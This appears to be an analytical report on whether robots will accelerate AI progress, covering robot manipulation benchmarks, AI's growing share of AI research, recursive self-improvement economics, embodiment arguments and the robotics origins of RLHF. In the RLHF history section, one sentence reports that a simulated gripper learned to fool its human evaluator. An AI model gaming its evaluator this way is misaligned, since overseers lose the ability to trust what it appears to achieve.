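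Even a good demonstration can fall far short of that standard. In an uncut, hour-long video, a humanoid made by the company Figure moved packages between conveyor belts, turning them so that a scanner could read their barcodes. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot was about four times slower than a worker. An accuracy of 95% means one failure in 20 packages, compared with one in 1,000 at 99.9%. Errors also compound when a task has several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and a failure at any of them ruins the task, the robot completes only about 60% of attempts.

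Results for laundry depend on the item. DYNA Robotics reported a 99.4% success rate over 24 hours of folding napkins, at about 60% of human speed. Physical Intelligence reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person.

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day and slow folding doesn't matter when nobody is home. But the longer day only partly makes up for the slower pace, since a robot that is four times slower than a person does in 20 hours what the person does in five.

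They consider generalisation the bigger problem. Most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one place, and few companies showed their robots coping with new objects or surroundings. Laundry and tidying were partial exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and an earlier model trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms it had never seen, though it often needed more than one try.

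Much of this evidence comes from videos that companies chose to publish. Independent testing is expensive because somebody has to own the robots and reset the scene after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also describes problems with RoboArena, a ranking in which volunteers compare pairs of policies. Some volunteer teams often left part of their assigned comparisons unfinished.

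Averages over many tasks also need careful interpretation. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its 88% figure from Stanford's yearly AI Index report. That failure rate is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% success rate for napkins unless the choice of tasks explains most of the difference.

### A household challenge

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of 15 household tasks, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to unlocking one with a key. He expected robots to manage some of the easiest within a month or two and the hardest after 12 to 18 months. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

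Holson had assumed that robots would need a sense of force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. The company's robots had only cameras, including some near the fingers that showed how the rubber fingertips and the objects bent under pressure. He had thought useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

Holson's forecast was wrong about how soon a robot would do these tasks at all, but the robot doesn't yet do them reliably. Rivière and Denain report that the company's attempts at the challenge succeeded about 52% of the time on average, after fewer than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks. The robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. It also turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Holson warns that a different table, different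 lighting or a different sock might make such a robot fail. He also points out that Waymo was driving cars on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

### Results since the review

Two weeks after Epoch AI's review, Physical Intelligence published results from working businesses. A robot folding laundry at a cleaner's ran without help 92% of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The laundry robot therefore still needed a person for about five minutes of every hour. The laundry trial would probably still move laundry up one level on Epoch AI's scale, to pilot deployment.

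In April, π0.7 provided better evidence of generalisation. It folded T-shirts using a two-armed industrial robot and succeeded 80% of the time, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data for that robot. Experienced operators did about as well when they first tried the task with the same arms. The company also reported that this one model matched the separate versions of π∗0.6 that had each practised laundry, espresso or boxes.

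In another, less clear test, the robot had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the company presented as a new combination of familiar skills. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5% of the time on its own and 95% when a person guided it through the steps. The Decoder found that the training data included a different robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, a task very close to the supposedly new one. Physical Intelligence concedes that its dataset is too large and varied to be certain which tasks are new. The model also can't carry out a long job, such as making toast, from a single command.

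In October, Physical Intelligence began letting other businesses train its models on their own recordings. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody in the cab. It also shows a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers used in robots of the same kind, after its maker, Almond, spent four days improving the model. These examples cover a wide range of machines, but the company published no success rates for them, so they don't show how reliable the robots are.

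### Is data the limit?

The largest manipulation models in Epoch AI's dataset typically used about 1% as much computation in training as frontier models in other fields. Epoch AI concludes that computing power does not seem to be limiting manipulation.

The share varies among the individual entries, which run to the middle of 2025. Google DeepMind's RT-2 used about 2.7% as much computation as GPT-4 in 2023. In 2025, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 used 5.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 0.1% of the approximately 5 × 10²⁶ used by xAI's Grok 4. Robot developers could therefore use far more computation than they do, if they had the money and a reason to spend it.

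Data isn't necessarily the limit. A robot needs new actions several times a second, so developers have a reason to keep its model small, and a small model takes less computation to train. Robotics start-ups also have smaller budgets than the companies that train frontier models.

The evidence about data is more persuasive. Holson estimates that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times more data, turning days of collection into weeks or months. The tidying model trained on about 104 homes performed almost as well as a version trained in the test homes, which suggests that enough variety can replace practice in a particular place. Companies are acting on this belief. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, which *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites, describes training on more than 100,000 hours of real movements. That is a lot for robotics, but a person has been awake for about that long by the age of 17.

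Simulation can supply some of what is missing. FetchMan, a system that used 150,000 simulated scenes, succeeded in 73.3% of attempts on a real humanoid. That is a good result for skills learned largely in simulation, but the robot still failed more than a quarter of the time.

Robots can also improve through practice. The screwdriver robot more than tripled its success rate this way, on a task for which good demonstrations are hard to collect. A shortage of data is probably the main reason robots fail with new objects and in new places, while precision seems to depend more on practice. Goldberg expects useful data to accumulate only after engineers have combined learning with older methods well enough for robots to work reliably. Robots that stay in use can then record their own work.

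### Moving to a new body

A language model runs on almost any suitable computer, but a robot model has to work through a particular set of arms, motors and fingers. Domae and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology use the term "embodiment gap" for the difference between what robots can share and what a particular robot can do. They divide the work that remains on a new robot into four stages.

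- Somebody has to connect the model's plan to skills that the robot has. "Pick up the cup" is useless until some piece of software can carry it out.
- The model's outputs have to match the robot's controls. Two robots may both accept an instruction to move the hand five centimetres forward and still behave differently.
- The robot has to make contact with suitable force. A hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp for the same cup.
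- The robot has to stop safely when something goes wrong, and then try again or recover.

Published success rates don show how much of this work was needed. Two models may both reach 90% on a new robot, one after an afternoon of adjustment and the other after months. In factories, specialist firms called system integrators have long done this work, relying heavily on experience that nobody has written down.

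Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage where most of the work remained. They placed none under safety and recovery, which they take as a sign that researchers have not yet made that stage a central goal. The sorting involved a good deal of judgement, since three researchers first classified the 21 independently and all chose the same stage for only 10.

The T-shirt result shows that a model can sometimes cross much of this gap without new demonstrations. But Physical Intelligence says commercial users usually still record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Nakamura (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, a Japanese article about the company's October service, adds that customers also have to connect and adjust the robot, test it on site, and deal with its failures. Several early users ran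 the model on remote computers, and some had trouble with the network connection.

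## The view that AI software will speed up before robots matter

Adapting a robot model to a new machine can take months of work on site. An AI system that improves AI software doesn't need this work, because it runs on ordinary computers inside the company that trained it. This is one reason to think that AI could speed up its own development while robots are still learning to handle unfamiliar objects.

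### Why cognitive work comes first

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. Cognitive tasks are less varied, especially in AI research. They produce more data, such as documents, meeting notes and possibly recordings of computer screens, while data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. And they happen entirely on computers, so they avoid many of the complications of the physical world.

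Robot developers already face this shortage of data, while programmers record much of their work as they do it. Forethought adds that AI companies can generate the data they need and have direct access to their own workflows. Data for chip research is harder to get because much of the knowledge passes from one engineer to another at other companies, and testing a new chip technology requires physical experiments. The argument is also weaker for parts of AI research that leave little record, such as judging which idea deserves an expensive experiment.

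Even if AI mastered both kinds of work at the same time, software would probably advance faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that a company could run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it had trained one. A company that perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them, and building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

### How long each loop takes

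The three feedback loops have different delays, and they also differ in how likely they are to accelerate and how far they could go. Forethought compares them using estimates it calls very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model, less for fine-tuning | 50% | A trillionfold |
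| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The percentages assume that AI has fully automated the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then arrives sooner. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would keep accelerating at 1.2, but at 0.4 it would jump when AI took over the research and then slow down.

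If a chip factory took two years to build, a laboratory could train eight models in succession in that time. Most of the software progress could therefore happen before robots had built anything useful. But Forethought thinks rapid software progress could plausibly slow after a gain of about a thousandfold, and much of the later progress would then come from chips. It also considers the chip production loop the most likely to accelerate eventually, since twice as many robots can build new robots roughly twice as fast.

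### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a measure of how much of its own research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds the problem, solves it, and tests and deploys the solution without human involvement.

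Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Other figures have risen even faster. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai describes a filing in which Anthropic attributed over 90% of its September code contributions to Claude. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

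The companies produced all these figures themselves, and Anthropic published the latest ones while preparing to sell shares to the public. The figures also measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became 45 times faster while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

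Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, made a more careful estimate from an earlier figure of an eightfold increase in code. He concluded that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, provided the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

Scarce human attention still limits AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. More capable software might need less supervision, so removing this limit doesn't require robots.

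### Whether progress has become faster

The pace of progress is better evidence than the amount of code. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of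 the acceleration.

This result conflicts with Anthropic's less than it seems to. If AI explains 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is less than double. METR's data also ran two months later and included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic's published estimates had risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 within weeks. He also concedes that the data for released models alone could be read as a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace.

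METR's estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the scores come from tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

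Progress can also speed up for other reasons. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning has therefore already affected the pace of AI, mainly through language models rather than robots.

AI research at Anthropic has probably become faster, although it is uncertain by how much. None of the evidence suggests that robots contributed.

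### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A loop can make progress faster without being strong enough to keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

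return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The first quantity is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

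They then compared two Claude models that were 16 points apart. When the first came out in February 2025, few studies showed a clear gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

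Anthropic's staff have since made larger claims. In October, users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This doesn't show the company has crossed the threshold, because a newer model presumably also scores higher on the index. METR considered the informal polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity isn't the same as the pace of a whole company.

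Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so a loop that is too weak today might become strong enough. They also warn that progress could accelerate only on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. In that case, faster software research might do little to help a robot work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Whether a shortage of chips could stop it

The main objection to the software-first view is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might end up waiting for computing time. Progress would then depend on chip production, and eventually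 perhaps on robots.

How serious this is depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like this one:

speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and C is compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, and a more negative value makes replacement harder. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. With compute held constant, more labour raises the speed by these factors:

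| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If ρ is −2, adding a very large number of AI researchers would barely speed up progress. If ρ is −0.4, adding them could make progress almost six times as fast at most. The first three rows show similar results for a tenfold increase in labour, so we can't tell from the modest acceleration seen so far which is right. The large differences appear only once AI supplies far more research labour than people do now.

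One reply is that compute has grown much faster than research staff over the past decade. If labour and compute were very poor substitutes, more chips should by now be almost useless without more people. But companies keep buying chips and still pay a great deal for good researchers, which suggests that neither input is a hard limit yet.

A different version of the objection survives, in which the scarce input is experiments large enough to show how a leading model will behave. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's AI chips and four- to fivefold in the compute used to train notable models. If a laboratory's chips and largest training runs grew at those rates, the number of experiments it could run at a fixed fraction of the size of its largest run would fall by between a sixth and a third each year. There is no historical precedent for labour growing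 a hundredfold while the number of such experiments stays flat. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale, so some improvements may be of little use without bigger training runs.

AI researchers could partly get around this by designing better experiments or making each one cheaper to run. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth if AI took over tasks quickly enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to unlimited growth within six years. But their model also lets higher economic output pay for more research, so it doesn't show that software alone could produce this growth.

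Direct measurements haven't settled the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues say the main attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research was inconclusive. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), said the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later assessment of Anthropic found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but the METR researchers changed their minds several times during the work and have little confidence in that conclusion.

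A shortage of compute would make chips more valuable, but it wouldn't necessarily make robots important. With ρ at −0.4 and 100 times the labour, doubling the compute would raise the speed from 3.9 to 7.0 times today's, whether people or robots built the chips. The supply of AI chips is already more than tripling each year without general-purpose robots. Some of the limits on using those chips are political. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, which using robots for construction could not have overcome. Robots would change the pace of AI only if they expanded the supply of compute faster than people and existing machines could, and did so while the software loop still needed it.

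## The view that learning through a body leads to more general AI

Robots could speed up AI development without building chips if acting in the physical world taught a model something it couldn't learn from text. This idea is older than language models, and its best-known defenders disagree about whether an AI system needs a body, or whether acting without one, or only watching, would be enough.

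### What text leaves out

Writers leave out what their readers already know. Few people write down how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato, because people learn this by handling them. A model trained on text can learn many true sentences about weight and softness without having to predict what a particular tomato will do under a particular pressure.

Acting also helps a learner find causes. An observer who sees two things happen together often can't tell whether one causes the other. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, list this among the limits of learning purely by observation, and add that a system that only observes has no built-in way to decide which data to collect next. A toddler who suspects that a switch controls a lamp can flip the switch several times, which separates its effect from everything else that happens when an adult walks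 into a dark room.

Some skills seem to come mainly from trying. Dupoux and colleagues cite research in which infants learning to walk started by rolling, crawling and taking wobbly steps, not by imitating adults. Babies, including those with hearing loss, also experiment with sounds unlike the speech around them. An AI model, by contrast, learns essentially nothing after its release. To teach it more, engineers have to collect new data and retrain it.

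Learning by action takes a great many attempts, and it works badly when there are too many possible actions or no clear reward. Dupoux and colleagues therefore want to combine it with learning by observation, which can supply compact descriptions of the world and predictions about it, leaving the system fewer possibilities to search by trial and error. Their proposal is a roadmap, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

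### Brooks and the order of evolution

Rodney Brooks, who now doubts that today's humanoids will learn real dexterity, made the classic argument for robots as the basis of AI. In 1991, many researchers still treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the design of computers had shaped this view, and that intelligence in living things is completely different. A later assessment of his work, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his objection to dividing the problem among specialists, which was that human-level intelligence was too complex and too little understood for anyone to know the right pieces. He proposed building complete but simple creatures that coped with real surroundings, then adding abilities in layers.

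Brooks's companion paper of the same year supported this with the timing of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both.

A system that could reason and use language without being able to move would be evidence against this view, and language models come close to being one. Brooks's defenders can answer that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, so evolution had already done the hard part. If so, his account of how intelligence first arose may still hold, but AI developers can start from the results of evolution without repeating the process.

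Critics made related points at the time. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but thought it could go only so far without concepts. Another reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient for AI research. It suggested that researchers study complete agents inside operating systems and databases, where experiments cost much less. Today's coding agents work in environments of this kind.

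### Experience without a body

Silver and Sutton (2025) emphasize acting in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI that imitates people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't go far beyond them, and that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. An agent's own experience doesn't run out in this way, because as the agent improves, it encounters new situations, which produce new data.

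Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any training in the physical world. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, using software that checked each step.

The case for physical experience is stronger in science. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits in objects, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got from one explanation to the other by making predictions and testing them. Reading more of the old texts would not have been enough. Even in science, though, an agent could run tests without a body of its own, by reading sensors, pointing a telescope remotely, or controlling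 a robotic arm in a laboratory.

This view would be hard to defend if models kept improving quickly through imitation alone, or if practice on problems with checkable answers never helped with anything else. So far the evidence is fairly favorable, since developers train the reasoning models behind the recent acceleration partly by reinforcement learning. But this practice consists mostly of mathematics, code and other work on computers, so it is much stronger evidence for the value of learning from experience than for learning through a body.

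Physical experience also takes time. Silver and Sutton note that a drug trial can't finish overnight, no matter how good the AI that designed the drug is, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. A large fleet of robots could collect experience in parallel, but it couldn't shorten a six-month experiment to a week. Simulation avoids the delay only where the simulator is accurate, which is why it has worked so well for teaching robots to walk. If general intelligence did depend on physical experience, AI would probably advance more slowly than the software-first view predicts, at least until there were many robots.

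### LeCun and learning by watching

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, left the company in November 2025 to found the start-up AMI. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, which predict how the physical world will change, including in response to actions. He accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code but says they will not lead to human-level intelligence.

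One of his arguments is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He said this at a conference in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In a 2024 version of the argument, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each of the two million nerve fibres from the eyes carries about 10 bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes by sight, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models at the time.

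Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. Most of what a child sees is almost the same as what it saw a moment earlier, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without sight. The calculation still shows that text is a small and unusual sample of what people experience.

LeCun's technical proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A system that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as the exact movement of leaves. JEPA predicts a summary instead. In a simplified form, training tries to reduce

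‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is what the camera shows now, y is what it shows later, a is the action in between, E is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and P is a network that predicts the later list from the earlier one. If E produced the same list for every image, the error would be zero and the system would have learned nothing, so developers have to add a safeguard against this. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training to predict, and not to reconstruct the picture, is what makes the lists useful for choosing actions.

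*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested the approach on a robot. The researchers first trained a network on internet video with no record of actions. They then froze that network and trained a new predictor on robot data to estimate the effect of each movement. According to *World Models* (2026), the first stage used over a million hours of video and the second fewer than 62 hours. To perform a task, the system compares possible movements by their predicted results and revises its plan as it goes. It could plan movements for real robot arms without rewards or task-specific training.

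That is good evidence that a model can learn useful physics by watching, but weak evidence that AI needs robots. The training data included more than 16,000 hours of internet video, filmed by people, for every hour of data from a robot. The published tests also measured only how well the model recognized movements, anticipated actions and controlled an arm, which doesn't show that it reasons better in general. LeCun's larger claim would look doubtful if language models became reliable at physical prediction and planning, or if world models improved for years without matching language models at other tasks. AMI has given no date for its first world model.

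### Methods that began on simulated bodies

One way robotics has already affected language models is through training methods. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO, an algorithm later used to train language models, largely on simulated robots. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and DeepMind had published their work on learning from human preferences, a method also later applied to language models. In that work, a simulated gripper learned to fool its evaluator.

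OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Its best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A backflip suits the method because anyone can recognise one and it is awkward to write a reward formula for it.

Hopper began by moving at random. A person compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a neural network learned to predict a reward r̂ for each moment, so that the total R̂ over a clip explained the choices:

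probability of choosing clip A over clip B = exp(R̂(A)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)))

If clip A's total is higher by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will choose it. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the updated policy produced new clips to compare. To make each answer as informative as possible, the researchers trained several reward networks and asked the person about the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. The simulated robot Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright after about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

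For the simulated robots, the researchers updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO. OpenAI combined human preferences with PPO to train the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. For these models, people compared written answers instead of clips. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

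Language-model developers have since changed the algorithms. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the model on the comparisons themselves and skips both the reward network and the trial and error. For mathematics and code, a common choice in published work is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward r, and the advantage of answer i is

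Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, the right ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch of data can change the policy, but it drops the critic, a second network that estimates future reward. A critic for a large language model can be as big as the model itself, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. The largest American companies rarely say which algorithms they use.

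The simulated bodies were useful to this research because they offered inexpensive practice and clear scores, as games did. The backflip researchers also tested their method on Atari video games, and Silver and Sutton trace reinforcement learning through backgammon, chess and Go as well as robotics. PPO would probably have been used on language models even if nobody had tried it on simulated bodies. Future work on robots may produce more generally useful methods, such as ways to learn from very few attempts, but it will do so because the problem is demanding, and other demanding problems could lead to the same methods.

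### Does robot data make a model better at other things?

The embodiment view predicts that a model trained on robot data will improve at tasks that involve no robot. This is a stronger claim than that both kinds of task can share an algorithm. Researchers could test it fairly by giving two copies of one model equal amounts of further training, one on robot data and the other on ordinary video or text, and then comparing them on questions about physics, planning, mathematics and code.

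Most published experiments test the reverse, whether general data improves robots. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) cites several in which adding pictures and text to robot training helped a robot handle new situations. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) added videos of people at work. The videos helped only after the robot model had been pretrained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. They then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the videos.

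Experiments that measure a model's general skills after robot training have mostly tested whether those skills got worse. For PaLM-E (2023), Google trained language models of different sizes on a mixture of images, text and robot data. The smallest lost 87% of its earlier performance at generating language, while the largest lost 4%. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so it may not have caused most of the loss, but the result suggests that a large model can learn physical tasks without losing much of its language ability.

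ChatVLA (2025) found that robot training overwrote links between images and words that the model had learned earlier. The researchers reduced the damage by reintroducing image and text data in stages and by giving robot control and general understanding partly separate parts of the network. Their model scored six times as high as an earlier robot model on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures. The gap shows how much of this ability the earlier model had lost or never had, but not that controlling a robot taught ChatVLA to answer the questions.

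Another 2025 study, VLM2VLA, described robot movements in ordinary words so that the new data looked more like the model's original training data. It then trained only a small number of added parameters. In tests that included more than 800 trials on real robots, the model largely kept its ability to answer questions about images. Like the previous study, this one showed a way to preserve an existing ability, not evidence that robot training improves it.

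When developers choose training data, they account for the risk that robot data will weaken a model's general understanding. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a model trained on data from 12 robot configurations, along with image captions, questions about images, and object-location tasks. If robot data reliably improved general understanding, developers would have less need to protect that understanding during training.

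None of this rules out a benefit, because developers have trained models on robot data only at a small scale. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that the most computation anyone had used specifically for robot training was about 10²³ operations, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. That was roughly a sixth of the model's total, with the rest coming from general pretraining, and about one five-thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A benefit might appear only at a much larger scale, as the benefit of human video did in robot training. It would probably appear first in questions about space, contact and movement, which are closest to what the robot practised.

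So far, robotics has gained more from general AI than it has contributed. Psiris and colleagues point out that the language and vision models in early robot systems were trained on web data that contained no robot actions or physical interaction. Frontier models have also become much better at coding, mathematics and research tasks without bodies. Those tests are weak evidence of whether a model could repair a pipe, so LeCun may still be right that something important is missing. But AI research relies most on coding and mathematics, so AI could speed up its own development even if the embodiment view were correct about intelligence as a whole.

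### Why OpenAI left robotics and came back

In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and the same training system as OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. In October 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional program calculated which faces to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers. The hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

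OpenAI decided to end this research in October 2020, which became public in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the robotics work, said that a shortage of data had held it back, while other fields had plenty. A spokesperson added that other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, led to faster progress. By then, the company had also seen what its text models could do. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, finished a few months after the cube project, took about 360 times as much computation to train, though the estimate for the cube project excludes the computation used to run the simulator.

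OpenAI had no robotics team when it released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and its first reasoning model. This shows that a developer could stay at the frontier without robots of its own, but it is only one company's history, and nobody knows what a robotics team would have contributed.

The company invested in several robot start-ups during this time and began hiring for a new robotics team around the start of 2025. In its job advertisements, it said the team aimed to build general-purpose robots and make progress towards human-level intelligence in changing, real-world settings. That wording is consistent with the embodiment view, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the company returned to robotics because language and vision models had made it possible to build robots with far less robot data than the old team needed.

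## The view that robots will remove the physical limits on AI

Robots could speed up AI development by building the chips and power stations it needs. This work now depends on human workers, so the number of available workers limits how fast it can be done. If robots did all of it, including making more robots, each round of production would enlarge the workforce for the next. Davidson and Hadshar expect this "industrial explosion" to begin after progress in AI software has sped up, and to go more slowly at first.

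### Three stages

The first gains would come from human workers. Once AI outperforms people at cognitive work, it could watch and listen to each manual worker through a phone, give advice in real time, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, while people leaving office jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in output, and they think this could happen within a few years.

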